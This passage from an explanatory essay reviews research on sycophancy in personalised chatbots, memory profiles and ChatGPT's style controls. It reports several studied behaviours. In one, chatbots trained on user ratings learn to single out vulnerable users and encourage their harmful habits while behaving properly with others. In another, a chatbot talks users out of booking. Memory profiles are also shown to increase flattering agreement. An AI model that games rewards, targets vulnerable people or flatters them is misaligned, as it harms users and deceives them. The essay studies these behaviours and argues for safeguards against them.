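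In the first experiment, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. In a second, based on the therapy-like conversations, only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not require so obvious a clue. When both kinds of user began with identical messages and differed only later in the conversation, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of the others.

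Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither was reliable. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

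The users were invented, and the researchers designed the users' ratings to reward harm. The booking tool also failed every time. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but they don't measure how often models learn such behaviour in products. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so the problem was not specific to one small model.

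A shared reward gives some protection against this, because a model trained on paid raters' judgements usually has no information about the individual rater and so can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A reward fitted to one person removes that protection. If someone reliably prefers to hear that their gambling will pay off, VPL or P-GenRM would treat this as a preference like any other, and predicting that person's choices more accurately would make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate adapter for each user would increase the effects they found, though they did not test this.

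### Memory, profiles and agreement

Real people's ratings don't favour agreement as strongly as those of Williams and colleagues' simulated users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable response in three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, they preferred it in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, which contains crowdworkers' choices, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is probably the better guide to the April 2025 update because its voters judge answers to their own questions, like people who rate ChatGPT's answers.

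Like training, a description of the user in the prompt can make a model more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers without context, then the estimated change in percentage points when the model also received a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

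| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. A language model judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

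Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users, each message containing a claim that they had labelled in advance. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Their table of results includes long conversations of about 32,000 tokens:

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
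|---|---|
| The user's profile alone | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on whether the profile fits the user. All 14 models became more agreeable when given the right profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and complete, whereas real memories are often patchy, so the averages don't predict how much agreement increases in actual use. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

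### The controls in ChatGPT

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour where this was "safe and feasible". By 2026 they could choose a personality, such as Professional, Friendly, Candid or Cynical. They could also set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji use, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less, using settings that OpenAI added in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) explains that custom instructions let users describe their role and preferences in their own words. Saved memories carry information from one conversation to another.

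OpenAI describes these controls as ways to guide the model's responses, not as changes to its rewards. *Shaping your agent's personality*, OpenAI's guide for developers, compares ChatGPT's personalities to descriptions that a developer writes into the system prompt. In a help article, OpenAI adds that the personalities change only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules, and that saved memories can override a chosen personality. Other companies also personalise through context. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history, and that Meta's assistant draws on activity on Facebook and Instagram.

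None of this lets users set a trade-off weight between, say, approval and candour. The settings are also meant to leave content unchanged. OpenAI explains in *Characteristics in ChatGPT* that reducing warmth should make the tone more neutral while keeping answers as long and complete as before. The article includes sample answers but no measurements, and Chang and colleagues found in tests of rewriting that models often make unrequested changes.

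### The October 2026 reports

In October 2026, a widely shared post claimed that ChatGPT was secretly writing a psychological profile of every user. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) traced the claim to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a February study by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026). They analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had donated their conversations.

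As Tech Times UK reported, ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, and 52% contained something psychological, such as a desire, belief or emotion. These are percentages of entries, not of users, and the study did not find that ChatGPT had built a comprehensive profile of every user. The wording of 84% of entries overlapped with the user's conversations, which suggests that most had some basis, but not that they were accurate. In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT recorded that a user liked Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands. Dash also warned that chatbots might reinforce people's beliefs and increase political polarisation, but the study did not test this.

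Other reports that month said ChatGPT was becoming less sycophantic. The Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér*, on PCWPlus.hu, drew on a Digital Trends story and used figures from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5. In targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements from real use, they fell by 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these are not new results about the models in use in October 2026. The results also depend on how sycophancy is defined. By Jain and colleagues' measure, 41% of answers from the later GPT 5.1 were still sycophantic.

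### Which choices users should have

Gârbacea's proposal to let users vary an assistant's style but not its accuracy or safety leaves open who sets the limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) divides the decisions into three tiers. In the first, the company that provides the model blocks material that is probably illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence, and nobody can lift the restriction. In the second, that company or one that builds a product on the model adds its own rules, such as requiring several viewpoints on contentious topics. In the third, users control whatever remains, so they might get a sarcastic assistant but not a racist one.

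This framework sets a minimum for safety for everyone but leaves honesty to depend on each company's rules. The best reason to set a minimum for honesty too is that people usually ask questions to learn the answer. Someone who asks whether a flight is booked doesn't benefit from a pleasing lie, and can't knowingly accept one as part of a trade-off.

The GPT-4o update is also a reason to give honesty a floor, like those in the threshold rules, instead of a trade-off weight, because other signals could outweigh the one that restrained sycophancy. But a floor only works if a test can detect when an answer falls below it, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it launched the update.

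One objection is that somebody has to set the limits. Kirk and colleagues criticise ordinary RLHF for imposing the judgements of a few developers and often fewer than 100 crowdworkers, yet their framework leaves many decisions to companies. In 2023 they acknowledged that they had not worked out which restrictions belong in which tier. In a later version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues expected some companies to allow far-left or far-right assistants and others to allow only centrist ones.

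They can reply that the law sets the outer limits and that a user who dislikes one company's rules can try another company. That is only partly reassuring, because companies may share an interest in pleasing users, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without these limits. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it was exploring democratic input on ChatGPT's defaults. This would make the choice of rules more legitimate, but a majority could still choose rules that serve a minority badly.

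The other objection is that an honesty floor is paternalistic. An adult may prefer comfort to correction, and Kirk and colleagues note that John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit personalisation that hurts nobody else. But an honesty floor leaves users free to ask for sympathy, fiction or praise of a draft's strengths, none of which requires a false claim. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people might not, on reflection, endorse the preferences a system infers from their behaviour. Someone trying to stop smoking may enjoy hearing that one cigarette is fine but not want an assistant that always says so. This reply is convincing for checkable facts and for goals users have stated themselves. It is much weaker on politics, religion or how to live, where a company that claims to know what people really want is being paternalistic.

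Style and honesty are hard to separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 admirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views and penalised challenging them. For each quality, they used reinforcement learning to train one version of Llama 3.2 3B to emphasise it and another to emphasise its opposite, with a language model applying the rules as the reward. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the versions that emphasised the qualities and 36.9% in those that emphasised the opposites. For supportiveness, the difference was 6 points. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 random qualities increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. But a user who asks for a more supportive assistant could get a less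 honest one, especially if the company implements the request through rewards. Banning false statements would not entirely prevent this, because an assistant can also flatter by leaving out an important objection.

A more practical safeguard is to limit when the model receives personal information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems could withhold a user's profile, or summarise it differently, when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. An assistant could then keep the user's chosen tone without information about which answer the user wants.
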